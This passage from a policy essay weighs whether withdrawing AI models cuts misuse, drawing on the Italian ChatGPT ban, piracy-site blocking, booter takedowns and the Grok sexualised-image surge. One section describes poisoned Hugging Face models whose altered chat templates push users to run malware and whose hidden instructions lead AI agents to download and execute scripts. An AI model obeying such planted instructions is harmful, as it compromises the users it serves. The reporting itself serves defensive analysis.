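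Even if nobody uses the time, a withdrawal still prevents the harm that misusers would have done during the delay. In the three-group example, that is 2.7 units of harm over three months.

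## Knowledge and tools users already have

The harm a withdrawal prevents during such a delay also depends on how much misusers still need the model. In the Tern example, the man with the pump program can keep using it without Tern, but he needs either Tern or skills he may never have learned to attack a different kind of pump.

A user can keep information, skill or artefacts from a model. Information is any fact or procedure that someone can write down, such as the explanation of why the pump program works. Skill is the ability to carry out a procedure and recover when it goes wrong. An artefact is a finished product, such as a program, an image, a design or a list of software flaws.

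The distinction between information and skill comes from research on how weapons expertise spreads. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who call knowledge "explicit" if people can put it into words or symbols and pass it on in documents. "Tacit" knowledge is what documents alone can't pass on. A chatbot's answer is a kind of document, so it can deliver explicit knowledge at once, but the user still has to acquire tacit knowledge through practice.

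### How each one ages

Information doesn't wear out and is easy to copy, but it goes out of date when the thing it describes changes. An artefact likewise works for as long as its target stays the same. The pump program stops working at a site once the operator installs a repair, while a fake sexual image can hurt its victim for as long as people can see it.

Skill lasts only while people practise and teach it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later team would have to reinvent part of the work rather than just copy it. In The Independent, they recall that Manhattan Project physicists expected making the bomb itself to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium, but the Los Alamos laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

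Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they only had to design the bomb on paper, so the result is weak evidence about the engineering that occupied thousands of people at Los Alamos.

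People may also gain less skill from a model than their results with it suggest. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a withdrawal. They gave people 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers already loaded. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The true gap was probably smaller, because the study screened out weak solvers more effectively in the unaided group. In a second experiment, with 585 people and better screening, the figures were 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for those who had not.

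In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group. People chose how to use GPT-5, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same weakness. Once help was no longer available, people who had asked for it got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Their scores while they had help also overstated how well they later did alone.

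These tasks were short and harmless, and Liu and colleagues didn't tie pay to correct answers. A criminal with money at stake will probably persist longer, and someone who studies with a model for months may learn a great deal. The results suggest only that a user who has a model do the work may keep what it produced but be unable to make another without the model.

### A software flaw

Suppose an attacker uses a hosted model to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it, and the provider withdraws the model the next day. The program keeps working on each vulnerable machine until the software's developer writes a fix and the machine's owner installs it. An attacker may already have used a hosted model this way. Google has identified a criminal who allegedly used AI to develop an attack on a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

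Developers can write a fix quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they took an average of two weeks for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, though that presumably covers only the flaws they fixed. But Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November and only 629 fixed, or about 12%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger.

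Some of the unfixed reports are false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. But developers at least know about the real flaws that have been reported to them. If an attacker keeps a flaw secret, the developer won't know to fix it until someone else finds it or notices an attack.

Owners then take weeks or months to install a fix. Verizon's annual survey of breaches found a median of 43 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Moody's, using different data, found 87 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Microsoft's figures, in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, range from about two weeks for Windows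 workstations to more than a year for some network equipment.

If owners install a fix at a steady rate and half have done so after 87 days, the share still exposed after *t* days is:

**2^(−t/87)**

After 19 days, the length of Fable 5's suspension, 86% would still be exposed. After four months, Epoch AI's estimate of the average open-weight lag, 38% would still be exposed. An attacker who kept a working program could therefore use it against many targets throughout the delay created by a withdrawal.

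Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Microsoft counted about 2,000 used in real attacks, out of nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999, according to Cybernews. Attackers had exploited about 1% of flaws discovered with AI by July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). They favour flaws that let them take control of a machine, so a saved list of a thousand ways to crash a program may be worth little to them.

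Besides having a program, an attacker also has to choose targets, adapt the program to the version each target runs, and decide what to do once inside. The security company Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked from July to September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). In the documented cases, people chose the targets, and AI helped make tactical decisions and carry them out. An attacker who loses the model no longer has this help, even though they still have the program.

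### A laboratory procedure

Someone with a complete written procedure for growing cells may still kill every batch. The cells may look unhealthy for a reason the procedure doesn't mention, or the person may contaminate them without noticing. A model can help with such problems only if the person can still consult it when they arise.

The best evidence on how much models help beginners in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them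 the methods.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% with only the internet. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate was wide, from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

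Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written answer can't.

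Models helped far more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This study and the laboratory trial used models of roughly the same generation but different people and measures, so their results can't be compared precisely. They do suggest that beginners can get good answers from a model and still fail at laboratory work.

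Hong and colleagues did not test a withdrawal. The group with models could use them in every session and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If this help added little to the chance of finishing, withdrawing the models in mid-2025 could not have reduced that chance by much. This conclusion applies to beginners using the models of that time. Models from 2026 may be better at diagnosing a failed step from a photograph, and a trained biologist may get more from the same answers.

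A third group could have tested withdrawal by using models for four weeks and then continuing with only their notes and the internet. If they kept advancing as fast as those who still had models, their saved information would have been enough. If they slowed to the pace of the internet group, they would have needed the models' continued help with troubleshooting. Because so few people finish making a virus, researchers would have to compare how many steps each group completed.

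### Whether a withdrawal comes too late

Critics of a late withdrawal can point out that users have already saved the model's answers, taught them to friends and posted them online, and that some have sold them as training data for other models. The provider's safeguards may not have blocked much. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting biological information that could be used for harm.

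The criticism is right about those answers and the people who have them. In the earlier formula, anything useful a person has kept raises *b*, the harm done with neither the model nor a substitute. A withdrawal would achieve nothing against people who give up looking for a substitute only if *b* rose to *h*, the harm they did with the model.

In the worked example, 800 casual users gave up after the withdrawal and did 0.001 units of harm each. Suppose 80 of them had kept a program that let them continue doing 0.010 units each, as they had before. The 800 would then do 1.52 units in total, instead of 0.8. The harm from all 1,000 casual users would still fall from 10 units to about 3.1, because most of them had kept nothing that could replace the model.

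People who turn to crime after the model is withdrawn can download a program someone has posted, but they can't ask the model to write one for a target nobody has attacked yet. Existing users have the same problem when they want something new. The withdrawal also interrupts anyone partway through a long project.

The effect of the interruption depends on how much work remains. Suppose a project has *r* difficult steps left, and a person completes each with probability *p* with the model's help and *q* without it. The chance of finishing is p^r with the model and q^r without. The table uses invented values of 90% for *p* and 70% for *q*.

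| Difficult steps left | Chance of finishing with the model | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

Withdrawing a model comes too late to stop someone who has no steps left, because he already has everything he needs. For someone with five steps left, it cuts the chance of finishing by more than two-thirds, assuming he gets only one try at each step. People in the laboratory trial could try as often as they liked, and losing the model may delay someone who can do the same rather than stop him.

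A user who expects a withdrawal can also prepare by asking the model to list likely problems and how to fix each one. He can then keep some of the help he would otherwise have needed from the model later. The list is useful only for problems that the model predicts and that he can recognise when they occur. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells would find it hard to tell which problem he has.

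### Harms that need one answer and harms that need continuing help

The same kind of crime can involve both one-time and repeated use of a model. For example, an attacker may need a model once to write a program and then every day to work through a victim's network.

| Harm | What a user can do with what he has kept | What still requires a model or another source of help |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through a software flaw | Run a finished program against machines that nobody has repaired | Adapt the program to other versions, or respond to defences inside a network |
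| Fake sexual images | Publish images he has already made | Make images of another person |
| Fraud by message | Send the same text to more people | Hold a different, convincing conversation with each victim |
| Dangerous laboratory work | Follow the written procedure | Work out why a step failed |

A fake image can do harm without further use of the model that made it, because publishing it takes no skill and it doesn't go out of date. Withdrawing the image generator therefore doesn't help a victim whose fake pictures are already online. That victim needs websites to remove them. Fraud by conversation needs new replies throughout, because each victim responds differently. A fraudster who loses the model has to write the replies himself or find a substitute, and he may handle fewer victims at once.

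Before deciding whether to withdraw a model, a provider could count how many accounts flagged for misusing it got what they wanted in one session and how many returned to the same project for weeks. If most returned, a withdrawal would interrupt a lot of unfinished work. The count would leave out misusers the provider never noticed, who may be the ones who ask a single careful question and don't come back.

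## How much small obstacles deter

The argument that leaky withdrawals are symbolic assumes that everyone who would misuse a model will obtain a substitute. This sets *d*, the share of a group that switches, at 100% in the formula for the harm a withdrawal removes. The best evidence on this assumption comes from similar cases, in which governments blocked a chatbot, blocked websites offering pirated films, or closed services that sold cyberattacks.

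### What a substitute costs its user

Friction has at least six components, and each deters different people.

| Component | What the user has to do | Who is likely to give up | Who will hardly notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Rent a machine or pay a hosting company | People who relied on a free service | Criminals who earn money from the crime |
| Time | Spend hours or days setting it up | People acting on impulse | Anyone with a long project |
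| Skill | Install the model and strip its safeguards | Beginners, unless someone has done it for them | Programmers |
| Search | Learn that a substitute exists and where it is | People outside the forums where others discuss it | Members of those forums |
| Trust | Judge whether a stranger's file is safe | People with savings and passwords on their only computer | Professionals with a spare machine |
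| Legal exposure | Risk a police visit or the sack | Teenagers and employees | State teams, and criminals beyond the reach of the police |

Some of these obstacles are already small. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) carries a Reuters report on a study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. Over 293 days they examined thousands of publicly reachable computers running open models, and found hundreds of cases where someone had removed the safeguards. They could read the owner's standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these instructions could enable harm. Criminals can also take over such computers and run models at someone else's expense.

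The study shows that people use substitutes. It doesn't show how many others looked for one and gave up, and *d* depends on that number.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, citing privacy concerns. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because programmers in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT.

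Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured the change among Italians from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change among Austrians and French over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

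Their main result is that Italian output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They measured output as the chance that a user published a finished version of a program on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from its normal level of about 2.4%. About 960 of the Italian users listed one, so the whole effect amounts to roughly two dozen fewer releases. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

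*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the first paper. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison, and separates users by whether they opened their account before 2017, a rough guide to experience. Instead of releases, it reports whether users did any coding work on a given day, how many of their proposed changes other programmers accepted, and whether they closed an "issue", a reported problem or request.

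Newer users did better without ChatGPT. For two business days they were about 10% more likely to do any coding work, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users did about as much as before but closed fewer issues, although the drop in closed issues was only weakly significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting beginners or giving them faulty code that they struggled to detect and repair.

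The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither finds a significant change in general coding activity across all the users it studied, and in both the losses were mainly among people with older accounts. The 50% figure is for software releases, which are rare and which the second paper doesn't report separately.

Italians also looked for ways round the ban, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The researchers estimate that the ban raised search interest in VPNs by 0.52, on a Google index that runs from 0 to 1, on the first working day after it began. Interest fell back over the next three days. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, stayed up by about a tenth all week. VPN searches may have fallen because people had found a VPN or because they had stopped looking. The researchers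 had no daily figures on VPN use, so they could not tell which.

The obstacle was small for many users. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, still worked in Italy, and guides to getting round the ban were online. But many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so employees had to weigh the time saved against the risk of trouble with their employer. A fraudster working at home had no such worry, so this kind of friction hinders lawful users more than criminals.

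Both papers measure lawful programming, so neither gives a value of *d* for people who misuse a model. A national block is also easier to evade than a worldwide withdrawal. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, but a VPN could not have given anyone access to Fable 5 while Anthropic had it switched off everywhere. The ChatGPT of 2023 was much worse at programming than current models, so beginners would probably lose more from a similar ban today.

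### Blocking one piracy site or fifty-three

Film piracy is closer to misuse, because the people involved are already breaking the law. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the United Kingdom. Internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site, in 2012. They blocked another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. The blocks did not remove any pirated films from the internet.

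A commercial panel recorded which sites people visited. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people by how often they had used the blocked sites beforehand. If the blocks had an effect, heavy users should have changed their behaviour more than light users.

Blocking only The Pirate Bay sent its users to other piracy sites and to VPN sites, and did not increase the use of legal services. After the two larger rounds of blocking, total piracy fell and affected users made 7–12% more visits to paid streaming services such as Netflix. The 2014 round also led to new paid subscriptions.

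Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the effort of finding another piracy site and learning to use it. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 53 may have to look for an unfamiliar one and risk a virus, which makes a subscription look better. Blocking many sites may also make people think that the authorities are serious about enforcement.

The film industry has an interest in these results. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose in an earlier version of the paper that their research programme received gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which they say had no control over the work. But the industry would not have wanted their finding on the single site, which agrees with a Dutch study that found no lasting fall in piracy after internet providers in the Netherlands blocked The Pirate Bay.

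A simple calculation shows why the number of substitutes matters so much. Suppose each misuser has a 30% chance of already knowing how to use any particular substitute, and that these chances are independent. The share who know at least one of *k* substitutes is then:

**1 − 0.7^k**

With ten substitutes, 97% of people know at least one. Removing one substitute lowers that only to 96%, removing seven lowers it to 66%, and removing nine lowers it to 30%. Each removal has a larger effect than the one before, as with the four companies that withdrew their models one after another.

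Later rounds of website blocking may also have less effect. Smith, Danaher and Telang suggest in *Website Blocking Revisited* that the people still pirating after several rounds may be more scattered across sites or less willing to pay for films.

Many open models are available, so deleting one model's download page is like blocking only The Pirate Bay. Removing every model altered for a particular abuse from a sharing site would be closer to the 2014 round of blocks. Even then, the comparison would overstate the effect of removing models, for two reasons. A pirate needs a working site whenever a new film comes out, but a person who has downloaded a model once can keep using it. Pirates could also get much the same films from a lawful service, whereas a hosted model with safeguards may refuse to help a fraudster.

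### Closing services that sell cyberattacks

A "booter" is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's use typically costs $10 to $20, and the customer needs almost no skill. Many victims seem to be people playing online games, and attacks rise in the school holidays. Booters resemble a hosted AI model in that they let people do harm they couldn't do by themselves.

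Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted weekly attacks with a network of decoy machines that booters unwittingly used. They built a statistical model of the normal trend and seasonal pattern from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. They found five, each following a known event. The last column below multiplies the average fall by how long it lasted.

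| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks avoided, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
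| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Taking down Webstresser, a single large booter, had the smallest effect, which took two weeks to appear. The FBI's operation took seven booters offline at once, including two of the three largest, and its effect lasted more than three times as long. The one large booter that survived took about 60% of the market as the market recovered. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name.

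The longest effect came when HackForums stopped letting booters advertise, even though this closed none of them. Customers had to find booters some other way and had nowhere obvious to ask which ones were honest. A replacement forum drew almost 800 members before it closed.

Legal warnings also seem to have deterred attacks. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The advertisements warned them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal but did not make booters harder to use. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before.

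One payment obstacle gave an almost direct measurement of *d*. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, customers of the booter vDOS could still pay in Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS's records in which only 11% of those who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have moved to another booter, so the share who went on attacking people may be higher than 11%.

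Collier and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, and they matched events to falls in attacks they had already found, so the timing of some police actions may have been a coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia, where customers had less to fear from Western police. In the Netherlands, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

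Other illegal markets may be harder to disrupt. In slides presenting the study, Collier and colleagues call it "unusual" that interventions work. Booters advertise openly, and many of their customers are young and unskilled. Someone who misuses an AI model out of spite or curiosity may behave like these customers, but a ransomware gang probably won't. The campaign against Cobalt Strike is a better comparison for gangs, but nobody has shown how many gangs moved to other tools.

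### Copies that nobody can vouch for

Users of a hosted model have to trust one known company, but people who use a saved or altered copy often have to trust an anonymous uploader, and some uploaders are criminals.

In November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five that carried malware or instructions for installing it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, explains both methods.

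In the first method, attackers attached a malicious Windows program to the end of the model file, in a part that the software for running models ignores, so the model worked normally. They also altered the template that formats conversations so that every answer began with a command. Chatting with the model did no damage, but a user who copied and ran the command released the program, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The second method targeted AI agents that can operate a computer, using hidden instructions to download and run a script without the user's involvement.

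The attackers seem to have aimed the first method at people looking for models without safeguards. 黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that they first offered clean models labelled "uncensored", waited for people to download them, and changed the templates on 26 November. Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads.

Five in 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, but people don't pick models at random, and attackers name malicious repositories after models that are in demand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 before the site removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number that the attackers had probably inflated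 to make the file look trustworthy. It also lists six related repositories, including one that claimed to offer a model distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, which someone who had just lost access to a Claude model might well search for.

The risk of malware deters only people who know about it. A cautious amateur may read about these cases and give up, while a careless one downloads the file and has his passwords stolen. A professional can scan the file first or run it on a machine with nothing worth stealing. Honest users who want a replacement for a withdrawn model face the same danger, which is a drawback of withdrawing it.

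### Whether the worst offenders are the ones who stay

Critics of friction reply that obstacles deter the idle and the incompetent but not the people who were most dangerous to begin with.

This is often right about who remains. In the worked example with three groups, casual users did 42% of the harm before the withdrawal and 18% after it, while the combined share of criminals and state teams rose from 58% to 82%. But total harm fell by 45%, and criminals and state teams each did less harm than before despite their larger combined share.

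How far the objection goes depends on how concentrated the harm is. Suppose determined people do a share *c* of the harm and no obstacle affects them, while friction stops a share *g* of the harm that everyone else does. The withdrawal then removes:

**(1 − c)·g**

If *g* is 80% and determined people do a fifth of the harm, the withdrawal removes 64% of it. If they do nine-tenths, it removes 8%. Fake sexual images are probably closer to the first case, because amateurs can make them and the harm is spread across many separate victims. Attacking a power grid or making a dangerous virus is closer to the second, because few people could succeed and a single success could do more harm than thousands of lesser crimes.

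The assumption that obstacles don't affect the most active people is itself open to question. Danaher and colleagues report average monthly visits to piracy sites in the three months before and after the 2014 blocks. Adding together the blocked and unblocked sites gives these totals:

| Earlier visits per month to the sites later blocked | People | All piracy visits before | All piracy visits after | Change |
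|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19,525 | 3.7 | 4.6 | +24% |
| 1–5 | 3,323 | 11.8 | 8.4 | −29% |
| 5–10 | 798 | 27.4 | 13.1 | −52% |
| 10–50 | 852 | 67.2 | 28.5 | −58% |
| More than 50 | 122 | 263.9 | 77.7 | −71% |

The heaviest users cut back most. The top two groups by usage, about 4% of the panel, made roughly 40% of all piracy visits before the blocks and 21% afterwards. If the blocks had deterred only lighter users, the heaviest users' share would have risen.

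Part of this pattern would have appeared without any blocking, because people who have had an unusually busy or quiet few months tend to return to their normal level. That probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its heaviest users increased their monthly visits to other torrent sites, which help users share files directly, from 80 to 103. In 2014 the heaviest users also reduced their visits to sites that nobody had blocked, from 179 to 62.

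A heavy user isn't necessarily determined, however. Someone may visit a piracy site every day because it is easy, and stop when it becomes a nuisance. Someone planning one serious attack may need a model only a few times and put up with any amount of nuisance to get it. To learn which kind of person does most of the harm with a particular model, a provider would need to rank banned users by the damage they attempted rather than the number of requests they sent.

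Small obstacles can also affect skilled people whose crimes depend on dull work. Collier and colleagues suggest in their slides that police should concentrate on the people who manage booters' servers, who have moderate technical skills and do tedious, low-status work. If a few of them quit, thousands of customers lose the service. The volunteers who strip safeguards from open models and repackage them for beginners may be in a similar position, although many of them seem to enjoy the work.

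## What a central service supplies that scattered copies do not

Someone who gets past these obstacles has a substitute, but it may be less useful than the hosted model was. The argument that leaky withdrawals are symbolic depends on the substitute being just as useful, which means setting *s* equal to *h* in the formula.

A model's abilities are in its weights, but a hosted service adds computers, a low price, and engineers who keep everything working. It can run hundreds of agents at once, each using the model to carry out a task by itself. It may also connect the model to tools such as web search, and a few services show the model's output to a large audience. A fraudster needs most of this to write to ten thousand people a day, but almost none of it to write to ten.

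### Running a trillion-parameter model at home

In the autumn of 2026 the French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters. To run such a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. Each parameter takes one byte if the file stores it in 8 bits, and half a byte in 4 bits. Many data-centre processors have 80 GB of memory, so the minimum numbers are:

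**8 bits: 1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB = 13.1, so 14 processors**

**4 bits: 525 GB ÷ 80 GB = 6.6, so 7 processors**

The actual 4-bit file is larger, about 610 GB according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), probably because it keeps some parts at higher precision. That raises the minimum from seven processors to eight. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 processors, which have more memory each, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

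Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces the computation it needs but not the memory, because different tokens use different parts of the model.

Volunteers have compressed the weights much further. Spider's Web reports that a version of about 298 GB runs on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, producing about 15 tokens a second. A typical gaming computer has 16 to 32 GB of memory. Such heavy compression usually reduces a model's ability, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much. An individual can therefore run one of the largest open models at home, but only slowly, on an unusually well-equipped computer, and perhaps with worse answers.

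### Renting the same model from someone else

A misuser doesn't need to own this equipment, because companies rent out access to open models. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, which Microsoft's cloud also offers. The table compares the Apple computer with Mistral's service. The token counts for each job are invented, and the prices cover only output tokens.

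| Job | Tokens produced | Time on one Apple computer | Price from Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reply to a fraud victim | 300 | 20 seconds | Less than a cent |
| 100,000 replies | 30 million | 23 days | $63 |
| 1 attack on a company network | 2 million | 37 hours | $4.20 |
| 1,000 attacks | 2 billion | 4.2 years | $4,200 |

The home computer would do somewhat better than this if it worked on several replies at once. But a hosting company still has a large advantage because it can load the model once on fast processors and share them among many customers, whereas a home copy serves one person and sits idle when that person is asleep.

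The objection is largely right about price, computing power and reliability. If a developer withdraws a hosted model and an equally good open model exists, a misuser can rent the open one for very little. But he needs a company to accept him as a customer, and that company can close his account.

The developer of an open model may also have some influence over these companies. Mistral's licence for Large 4 lets anyone use and alter the weights and build them into a product, but companies need an agreement with Mistral to sell access to the model as a service. If Mistral came to think the model was dangerous, it could refuse new agreements and, if their terms allowed, end existing ones. Microsoft could not do this with WizardLM-2, which it released under a more permissive licence.

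If lawful hosts withdrew the model, it would make little difference to someone planning one attack, who could wait 37 hours for a home computer to do the work. But someone planning a thousand attacks would have to rent processors and install the model themselves, or find a host that ignored the licence.

### Grok's image editing on X

Computing power matters much less for fake sexual images, because open image models already ran on ordinary laptops. Yet the number of such images grew enormously when a mainstream service added an image tool in the winter of 2025–26. This suggests that the effect of withdrawing a model depends on more than how capable the substitutes are.

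Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has its own account on X, and users could reply publicly to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, found that simple requests were enough and users didn't need to get around any safeguards. It also found that 95% of the messages addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts.

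Such requests increased during December 2025 and surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

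Researchers used different methods to estimate how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days and classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. That implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized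 Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether the people shown had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show the person who requested them, or no real person.

The group found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in its sample, and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly.

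Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, compared Grok with specialised websites over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the top five other sites averaged 79, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). It is unclear whether 79 is the average for each site, which would make Grok's output about 17 times that of the five combined, or the average for all five together, which would make it about 85 times.

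Both ratios overstate Grok's share of the harm. Many of Grok's pictures on X showed people in bikinis, while specialised tools often produce full nudity. Oh's comparison also leaves out images people made on their own computers and never posted. But a victim whose altered picture appears under her own post, where friends and colleagues can see it, may suffer more than one whose picture stays on a stranger's computer.

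X supplied both convenience and an audience. *AI TFSV Counter* quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as saying that users of hosted AI pornography services type or select what they want to see, without having to download or run any programs. On X, they didn't have to find a specialised service either. According to AI Forensics, each picture was one click away from more than 500 million users.

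Some of the audience probably became misusers too. Someone who had never looked for a nudifying tool could see strangers using Grok as one and copy their request in a few seconds. When the service stops, that person may not look for a substitute, because they never set out to find the first tool. The number of people who would misuse a model, *n*, is fixed in the earlier formula, but a withdrawal that ends the public display can reduce *n* as well as how much each misuser produces.

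### What changed after X restricted Grok

On 8 or 9 January, X limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, according to DW, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also said it had started to block some image requests based on the user's location. Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not cover Grok's app or website.

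This was an unusual partial withdrawal. xAI kept the model running and its abilities largely available, but removed the easiest way for the public to use them.

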